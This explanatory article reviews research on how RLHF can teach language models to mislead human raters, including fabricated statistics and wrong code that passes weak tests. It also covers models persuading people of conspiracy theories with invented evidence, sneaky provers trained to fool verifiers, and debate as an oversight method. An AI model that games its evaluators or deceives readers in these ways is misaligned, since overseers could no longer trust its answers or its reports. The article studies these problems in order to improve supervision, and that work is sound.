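One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It uses a secret formula and can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and colleagues had built a model with three short rules that was about as accurate. The model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. A defendant can check whether the court entered the right age and number of offences. Rudin warns that with a black box, a typing error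 could go unnoticed and keep someone in prison for longer.

Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, a simpler model need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age and criminal record. Many models often predict about equally well from such data, and some of them are likely to be simple. This argument is harder to apply to chatbots, because nobody has built a model that can do the same range of work and is simple enough for a person to follow.

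The three rules show which facts led to the prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, so a court can correct a mistake in those facts or decide that it is unfair to count someone's age against them. The rules can't show whether that prediction is correct.

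## How training for human approval produces convincing errors

Companies that train chatbots also have to judge answers that come without a proof that people can check. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate the chatbot's answers, and the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. The chatbot then answers many more questions, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answer that the reward model scores highly.

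Human raters miss some mistakes. When they approve a wrong answer, training makes similar answers more likely, just as it would if the answer were right. If raters usually catch clumsy mistakes but miss polished ones, training can replace the clumsy mistakes with polished ones. This can happen even if nobody wants the model to mislead anyone.

Suppose a model gets 50 out of 100 questions right. Raters approve 90% of its right answers, 10% of its obvious mistakes and 60% of its subtle ones. If 40 of its 50 mistakes are obvious, raters approve 45 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If training changes the mix to 10 obvious mistakes and 40 subtle ones, they approve 45 right answers and 25 wrong ones. The model is still right half the time, but its approval rate has risen from 55% to 70%, and the share of its wrong answers that raters approve has risen from 20% to 50%.

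These raters prefer right answers to subtle mistakes, so a model that can learn to answer more questions correctly gains the most approval by doing so. The danger is greatest on questions the model can't learn to answer, because it can win approval on those only by making its mistakes harder to see.

### An experiment with small models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They distinguished three rewards:

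- R* is true correctness, which is what developers want but usually can't afford to measure for every answer.
- R-human is the judgement of people with limited time.
- R-train is a cheap automatic stand-in for R-human, and the only one of the three that the model trains on.

Because R-train imitates human judgement, it can share people's blind spots. A model that exploits them may also fool people, so R-train and R-human can both rise while R* stays the same.

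The experiment used two models, each with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small even then. One, built on Meta's Llama 2, read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve assigned problems.

For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two versions of R-train. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. For the programs, R-train checked only whether a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This crude stand-in matched the programmers' judgements almost as well as the programmers matched each other's.

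Thirty-five readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, so at an ordinary pace the readers could read only about a fifth of one in three minutes.

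| Task and R-train | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgements, before and after | Wrong-answer acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. To measure how often people accepted wrong answers, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training and ran slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless either.

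Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on R*. These models became more accurate, and the rate at which readers accepted wrong answers rose much less than with R-train. This suggests that the flaws in R-train caused most of the increase. But the training rewarded the reading model only for its choice of answer, so its arguments were often unconvincing, and many readers said they were unsure.

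### What the convincing errors looked like

Before RLHF, the reading model's explanations sometimes supported one answer at the start and the other by the end. After RLHF, they supported its chosen answer more consistently, even when that answer was wrong. The model also got better at selecting or inventing evidence.

One question was about the effects of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, which are free to read. The model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. It cited gains of billions of dollars a year for the British and American economies, and a reader agreed because of the "statement and statistics". Wen and colleagues describe the figures as fabricated. Even real gains for a whole economy would not show that publishers' incomes would rise.

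The programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests. Some passed all of the three to five tests a programmer wrote for them, while before RLHF the model's wrong programs typically failed the first. One approved program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. The programmer rejected the pre-RLHF model's program for that problem, though it passed 58.3%.

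Wrong programs also became harder to read after RLHF, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions (small named parts that each do one job). Programmers who couldn't follow the code had to rely on tests, which these programs were good at passing.

Automatic checkers can create the same problem if they accept wrong answers. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes an experiment with 64 questions in which the checker accepted one chosen wrong answer to each. Models exploited the checker more when many questions shared the same wrong answer, even though it made the same number of mistakes in every version of the experiment. If human ratings work similarly, a habit that wins approval on many subjects, such as quoting impressive statistics, may spread more easily than a trick that works on one question. The paper also cites work suggesting that most such errors predate this training, so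 it is disputed how many the training adds.

### Problems with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o classified about 87% of the questions as unanswerable from that excerpt. The reward model received the question, both possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage.

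The reading model therefore usually lacked the information to determine the right answer, and the reward model had no passage to check the answer against. Making the argument more persuasive was almost the only way to get a higher score.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena preferences. With the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell.

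Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because human evaluators can't read everything either. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, which stood in for people with three minutes per question, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions couldn't read the passages. The original paper doesn't mention this problem, which a company training a chatbot would normally try to avoid.

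The two reading results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the test with human readers, so they haven't shown that the corrected training is harmless. A model that is right 72% of the time still makes mistakes, and those mistakes could have become more convincing even as they became less frequent.

The programming result has held up better, partly because nobody has rerun the experiment with corrections. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense programs that programmers found hard to read.

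Chandna and colleagues say that training for human approval has already produced models that misled users of real products. In these cases, companies trained the models on feedback from users rather than from paid raters.

Some evidence suggests related changes in newer models. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compared versions of Llama 3.1 before and after reinforcement learning. Self-praise rose by 11 percentage points in a version that answered directly and by 22 points in one that reasoned first. Both versions also ended more replies with attempts to keep the user talking. Self-praise may raise a reader's confidence without helping them check anything, but the comparison didn't test whether people accepted more wrong answers.

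### Whether persuasion favours the truth

If true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones, training a model to persuade people would also push it towards the truth. Costello and colleagues tested this fairly directly in four experiments on conspiracy theories, with 3,996 people in total. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it (11.9 points versus 12.9), as did the unguarded version described earlier.

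The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |

Truth had no consistent advantage across these models. Making more false claims didn't make a model more persuasive either, since Claude made the fewest of the three and raised belief the most. Belief fell by 14 points with GPT-5.2, which rarely followed the instruction to support a theory.

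As described earlier, ordinary GPT-4o raised belief much less when told to use only accurate arguments. With that instruction, 5.9% of the claims it made for the theories were false, down from 22.8%. In about 15% of conversations, it didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it was still 64% as persuasive as without the instruction.

The AI did this largely by selecting true facts that pointed to a false conclusion, or by leaving out their context. A reader who looked up each fact would find most of them correct and might then trust the conclusion more. To check the conclusion, the reader would also need to know what the AI had left out, as with the five favourable drug studies.

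Two other results are more encouraging. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims left people believing the theory about 6 points less than at the start. In the fourth, people also wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. After hearing arguments against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 points. Arguments for it raised that proportion by at most 9 points with any model, which may mean that people are more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe.

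### Persuasive methods and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested which methods make AI more persuasive. Almost 77,000 people in the UK took part, and most of them discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers measured how far people's agreement with a policy moved on a 100-point scale. They also used an AI with web search to check the models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings.

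In a method that closely resembled training for approval, researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

Other methods reduced accuracy more. Models were most persuasive when instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence, but only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were then accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its accuracy was 12.5 points lower. The two versions were probably about the same size, so OpenAI's later training probably explains both differences. OpenAI hasn't published enough about that training to show whether human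 approval was responsible.

The false claims may have been a side effect of making more claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it didn't become more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, models that made more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims.

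### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with expert human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to prepare. The AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with an unrelated conversation, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

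The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It also made fewer checkable claims under the limit, down from about 37 per conversation to 12.

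Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable.

These experiments show that people noticed little about the accuracy of the claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). The experiments don't measure how often people accept wrong answers, because policy questions usually have no agreed right answer.

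A typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes, so 37 claims would mean about one every 23 seconds. Few people could check claims that quickly. Training a chatbot on ratings from people in this position would do little to discourage false claims, unless the raters had the time and means to look them up.

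## Training models to write solutions that weaker readers can check

Training on human ratings can encourage convincing mistakes because it rewards answers that raters approve, including wrong ones. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) instead rewarded a large model for solving school maths problems in ways that a much smaller model could check. They also kept retraining the smaller model on wrong solutions written to fool it. They hoped that people would also find the large model's solutions easier to check, a property they call legibility.

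The method is a version of the prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier scores how likely each is to be correct.

### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues call a prover checkable by a given verifier if the pair meets two conditions:

Completeness: for every x in X, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1

Soundness: for every π′ in H and every x in X, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0

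The symbols have these meanings:

- x is a problem, and X is the set of all the problems in question.
- π is the prover, and π(x) is the solution it writes for x, including a final answer.
- correct(x, π(x)) is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- v(x, π(x)) is the verifier's score for the solution, from 0 (certainly wrong) to 1 (certainly right).
- H is the family of models that the prover belongs to, and π′ is any model in that family, including one trained to deceive.

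Completeness requires the prover to solve every problem and the verifier to accept all of its solutions. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution that any model of the same kind as the prover could write. A verifier can easily satisfy soundness alone by rejecting everything, or completeness alone by accepting everything if the prover is always right.

A merely persuasive explanation can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, a prover can write "numbers of this kind usually have factors" about the prime 8,629, but it can't give two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,629.

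Soundness is also stricter than the test in most experiments, which measure only how often participants accept the wrong answers they happen to see. No person or neural network is likely to meet this standard perfectly. Kirchner and colleagues aimed for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that is hard to fool with a limited set of attacks.

They also proved that the two conditions hold exactly when the game has a certain equilibrium, assuming the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. In this equilibrium, the verifier commits to its scores first, the prover responds as well as it can, and neither gains by changing. The verifier can't give any credit to a wrong solution, because a sneaky prover could exploit it. Real models can't consider every possible solution, and training them doesn't guarantee that they will reach this equilibrium.

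### One round of training

The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and from about 100,000 similar ones generated by ChatGPT. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family, but the initial training of the verifier had used about a thousand times less computing power. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
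2. The prover practised against this verifier. Its instructions told it to be either helpful or sneaky. It earned rewards for convincing correct solutions in the helpful role and for convincing wrong ones in the sneaky role.

Both models then went back to their original state for the next round, and only the verifier's collection of examples changed.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), includes a problem in which Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. Shawna is therefore 9, and her father is 45. In the first round, a sneaky solution followed the right steps but claimed that 5 × 9 is 36. In the third round, a sneaky solution said that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader who checks only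 the arithmetic will miss that the first one uses 5 instead of Aliya's age.

The prover's reward depends on V′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem:

- If V′ is above zero and the solution suits the prover's role, the reward is V′.
- If V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role, the reward is −V′.
- If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1.

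In the table below, the scores and the last solution are invented.

| Solution | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ends in 45 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| Uses the wrong number, ends in 75 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Multiplies wrongly, ends in 36 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rambles, ends in 20 | −1.8 | −2.3 | −1 | −1 |

In the sneaky role, the prover earns the most reward for the solution that ends in 75, so training makes solutions like it more likely. The rambling solution is also wrong, but it loses a point because it doesn't convince the verifier.

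Solutions like these then become examples for the next verifier. Kirchner and colleagues gave the two models separate sets of problems, so the verifier would meet this kind of mistake in other problems. It trains on pairs of solutions, one correct and one wrong, and its scores imply a probability that it has the right one on top:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of correct solution − score of wrong solution))

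If the correct solution scores 1.8 and the wrong one 1.4, P is about 60%, and training adjusts the verifier to raise it. Suppose the new verifier learns to compare the numbers in a solution with those in the question, which lowers the wrong solution's score to −1.2. P then rises to about 95%, and the sneaky prover needs a different way to get high scores for wrong solutions.

The verifier might learn to recognise whether a solution came from the prover's helpful or sneaky role, without checking whether the solution is right. In the first round, a very small model could learn to tell the two kinds of solution apart almost perfectly, but by the last round it could do little better than guess, so the verifier could no longer rely on obvious differences in style. When the researchers tried a reward that put the prover's role ahead of how convincing it was, the two styles stayed distinct, and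 the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool.

### What people could check

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging solutions from less heavily trained models.

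After the game, the helpful prover solved more problems than the original model, and people judged its solutions about as accurately as they had judged the original model's. But its accuracy rose only about half as much as that of the prover trained purely for right answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other, which would mean the original model started at about 40%. The 20-point difference is called the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to make its solutions easier to check.

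In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements. They had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without scratch paper or a calculator. Right and wrong solutions were balanced, so someone who accepted everything would have been right about half the time.

The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's ordinary mistakes, and none came from the sneaky prover. The test therefore shows that people could tell the helpful prover's right solutions from its wrong ones, but not that they could resist a model trained to deceive them. Raters were also instructed to judge the whole solution, while the researchers sorted solutions by their final answers, so a rater who rejected a bad argument for a right answer would apparently have been counted as mistaken.

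The evidence on sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had a minute for each solution. Their accuracy was fairly high at first but fell in later rounds. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so the fall may be due to tiredness, or it may have been larger without the practice they gained. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

Published examples suggest that the sneaky solutions became subtler. An early one discusses why someone might sell lemonade instead of calculating how many glasses are left. A later one works out the cost of painting three rooms and makes one error, giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The solution then rounds up to whole gallons, so its total includes four gallons of paint instead of three.

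Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, as in ordinary training on human ratings. They still retrained the verifier between rounds. The verifier became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not improve significantly in the pilot. The comparison is too weak to show that the separate roles made the difference.

The method also seemed to need the right size gap between the models. With a verifier 10,000 times smaller than the prover, training was unstable and produced nonsense. When the two were the same size, the prover did well, but people found its solutions hard to read and the verifier didn't become more robust. Different settings might have fixed either problem.

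### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer in whatever way worked best, and a second could turn its working into something readable. Kim and Lee tested a version of this idea in 2026. They first changed the definition of completeness:

Completeness: for every x in X, if correct(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1

Under this definition, a model can get some problems wrong and still write checkable solutions to the others.

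Kim and Lee trained a solver, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, to get right answers and left it unchanged after that. They trained a second copy of Llama 2 as a translator, which rewrites the solver's working to convince a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters but has to keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator is told the true answer and has to argue convincingly for a wrong one.

They call a translation "faithful" if it ends in the solver's answer. This is narrower than the usual meaning, because the translation need not describe how the solver reached that answer.

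| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in 2024 | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy had to be close to the solver's. The comparison with the single prover may exaggerate the legibility tax, because that prover could not reason privately before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain part of the gap.

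The translations weren't tested on people, so nobody knows whether they help people check answers. One example gives some reason to doubt that they do. The task is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the translator wrote out 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, it listed 42 and 126 and then gave the answer 168, without showing the addition. The trained sneaky translator listed the same two numbers and then gave the answer 126. To tell which answer is right, the reader has to notice that the question is about the total and add the numbers, which is easy here but could be harder in a longer solution.

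About 43% of the translator's answers were wrong, so the way it writes up wrong answers also matters. During training, every translation of a wrong answer lost points, but those that the verifier scored as less convincing than average lost the most. Training therefore gave the translator little incentive to make the solver's mistakes easy to see.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found that rewriting alone may not be enough to make solutions easier to check. They asked a model to make solutions more structured, more professional or simpler without changing the answer. They then had other AI models judge the solutions, and scored how well the judges told right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On grade-school problems, all three styles lowered the score for every model tested, by up to 0.08.

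Rewriting worked better when the model compared each solution with several others to the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 on grade-school and competition mathematics. Unlike a change of style, it gave the judges new information. Kim and Lee's translator may also do better than the simple rewrites, because it was trained against a verifier instead of following instructions about style.

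### Whether better models are harder to check

The 2024 results came from school arithmetic problems, and by late 2026, AI systems were proving research-level theorems. The legibility tax measured in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to its size now, but newer work suggests that accuracy and legibility can still diverge.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weak models could finish problems when given the beginnings of reasoning traces from 12 stronger models. More accurate strong models tended to produce less helpful traces, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked second to last for usefulness to weak models, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first.

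These tests used only traces that led to right answers, so they measured whether a weak model could follow good reasoning but not whether it could reject bad reasoning. Zhu and colleagues tested both and found that the judges had particular trouble with wrong answers from more accurate models. Those models may make more convincing mistakes, or they may make mistakes only on questions that are harder to judge. Zhu and colleagues tried to account for difficulty by separating the answers that the judges had assessed correctly without an explanation from the rest, but this adjustment is rough.

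### Known answers and limited attacks

Both versions of the game need problems with known answers, because training requires separating correct solutions from wrong ones. This requirement is easy to meet for school arithmetic, but many people ask AI systems questions because they don't know the answer.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a verifier to predict the grades mathematicians gave to some AI-written proofs. At first, the verifier could get the right grade while inventing mistakes, so the researchers trained another model to check its criticisms. They then used the resulting verifier to grade proofs from a model learning to write them. In the last two rounds, automatic checks replaced the human graders.

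The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. But the training didn't use a sneaky prover, and the same model ended up both writing and checking proofs. Shao and colleagues had experts assess the results but didn't test whether less skilled readers could check them.

A weak verifier also needs to know enough about the subject to tell whether the steps are true, however clearly they are written. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), an AI verifier questioned another AI about its answers. The verifier did well on graduate-level chemistry and physics, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the answers it accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected.

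The 2024 experiment also tested soundness against only three kinds of attack, all using sneaky provers trained in related ways. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier about 100 times smaller than the prover. A verifier 1,000 times smaller remained vulnerable to two attacks until the fourth round. Kirchner and colleagues say these tests are far from complete, and other attacks might have worked.

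A learned verifier can have weaknesses that the people it stands in for don't share. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), models in training fooled a verifier with a single curly bracket or a long string of meaningless text, both of which a person would immediately reject.

Some methods don't rely on a learned verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, by Amit and colleagues, in which people specify the verifier by hand and soundness has to hold against every prover. Lean's kernel gives similar assurance for formal proofs. But nobody knows how to write such a verifier for most everyday questions.

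Checkability training also produces a model that is better at deceiving. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions, so anyone who can change the instructions can ask for subtly wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using these solutions to train AI critics. Like an opponent in a debate, such a critic could help readers who would otherwise see only the sneaky prover's side.

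## Showing the case for and against an answer

A reader who sees only a good argument for an answer doesn't know how strong the argument against it could be. Seeing both arguments shows the reader how convincing the case for a wrong answer can be, and may also reveal the step where that case fails.

The chatbot that called 8,633 prime had stopped dividing too early. If a second AI replies that 89 × 97 = 8,633, a reader can confirm the mistake by multiplying, without knowing how far the chatbot should have searched.

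An opponent can also help when the first answer is right. Proving by division that 8,629 is prime is slow. But if the second AI is trying to win and could easily find any factors, its failure to name a pair that works is good evidence that there are none. If it makes up a pair, a person can multiply the two numbers and see that they don't give 8,629.

Most of the benefit in these examples comes from the reply. Suppose the case for a true answer looks strong 90% of the time, and the case for a false one 60% of the time. A reader who sees only one case, which is for the wrong answer half the time, and accepts it only if it looks strong will be right 65% of the time. A reader who sees separate cases for both answers, chooses the stronger and guesses when they look equal will also be right 65% of the time. Seeing both does help the reader learn when to be unsure, because when only one case looks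 strong, it is the case for the true answer six times out of seven.

Now suppose the two sides can reply to each other, and the replies expose half of the false cases that looked strong. The reader is then right 80% of the time. If replies from the false side also make a third of the strong true cases look weak, accuracy falls back to 65%. Opposing arguments therefore help only if the true side is easier to defend and the reader can judge the point in dispute.

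### Explanations for both answers

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false. The claims, such as one about how many moons Neptune has, came from a game in which people try to fool each other using facts from Wikipedia.

People judging claims alone were right 59% of the time. With ten relevant Wikipedia passages, they were right 73% of the time and took about two and a half minutes per claim. With a ChatGPT explanation based on the same passages, they were right 74% of the time and took about one minute per claim.

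ChatGPT's answers were right for 78% of the claims, and people tended to follow them whether they were right or wrong. Si and colleagues therefore gave another group two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false, without saying which ChatGPT favoured. The table shows how often each group's answers matched ChatGPT's, whether or not the group had seen ChatGPT's answers.

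| What people saw | Same answer when ChatGPT was right | Same answer when ChatGPT was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| One explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 44% | 29 points |
| One explanation and passages | 87% | 57% | 30 points |

Explaining both sides made people much less likely to choose ChatGPT's wrong answers, but also less likely to choose its right ones. The figures imply that they were right about 69% of the time, slightly less often than people who saw one explanation or the passages. Each group had only 16 people, so small differences mean little. Arguments on both sides had a similar effect on wrong answers in Palod and colleagues' experiment, though that effect could have been due to chance.

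One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The explanation supporting the claim repeated that he ranked third, while the opposing one correctly said he ranked fifth. A reader of both would know what to look up, but couldn't tell from the explanations alone which number was right.

About 42% of the reasons people gave for their decisions compared how strong the two explanations seemed. In another 27%, people noticed that both explanations supported the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other one. This clue depends on the AI being bad at arguing for false claims. The newer models that Costello and colleagues told to promote conspiracy theories were much better at it.

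### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed letting the two sides answer each other in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Later experiments mostly follow these steps:

1. A judge receives a question with two possible answers, and each of two debaters receives one answer to defend.
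2. Both debaters write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. They reply to each other for several rounds, and in some versions the judge can ask questions.
4. The judge chooses an answer or says how likely each one is.

If developers use debate for training, they reward the debater that convinces the judge. Its opponent gains by exposing false claims, so lying should become a losing strategy, provided that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, the debaters also narrow their disagreement to one small point, so the judge doesn't have to assess the whole argument. They tested only a simple version of debate, using images of handwritten digits.

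Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge can question the adviser. They assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. The adviser tries to convince the judge either way, so consultancy directly models a persuasive explanation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge, although a chatbot usually chooses its own answer and may be right far more than half the time.

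### Debates about stories

Early results were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 14 hired writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of about 5,000 words. The writers added short extracts from the story and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story, too little time to read it.

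Judges did best when they saw the story and the extracts without the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments might have failed to help because neither writer could respond to the other. But when they added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

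In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the questions were similar, but the judges couldn't read the story. Debaters could reveal short quotations from it, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were exact. Most of the 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, were on New York University's debate team. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Debates were also about a third shorter.

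Judges could continue for as long as they liked, but each extra round cost them points:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who is 90% sure scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, before any penalty for continuing. A judge who gives both answers 50% at the start scores −1. The average was −0.89 for human debates and −1.24 for human consultancies. Judges of consultancies were usually right, but on average they would have scored better by giving both answers 50% at the start.

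Replacing the human debaters with GPT-4 removed the advantage of debate. GPT-4 repeated quotations and rarely answered its opponent's points. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better debates from a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, by having it write 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive one. Debates and consultancies had the same total word limit. The 21 human judges, selected from 30 after training, couldn't read the stories. People who saw neither the story nor any arguments answered correctly 60% of the time.

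| Judges | Debaters or adviser | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 74% | 84% |
| People (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| People (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| AI models (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 76% |

The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helped. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the consultancies human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. These advisers often chose genuine quotations that seemed to support their answer and left out the ones that would have disproved it. The judge couldn't tell whether an adviser was hiding a passage or no such passage existed. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage.

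This works only if the opponent finds the passage. When judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Better debaters should make this mistake less often, but they may also defend wrong answers better.

### How much the quotations matter

The judges in these experiments could trust the quotations because software had checked them against the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

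In a test with AI judges, accuracy fell when debaters could make arguments but not use the quotation system, because lying was easier. But the judges did best when they saw only quotations. Adding arguments made them less accurate in both debates and consultancies.

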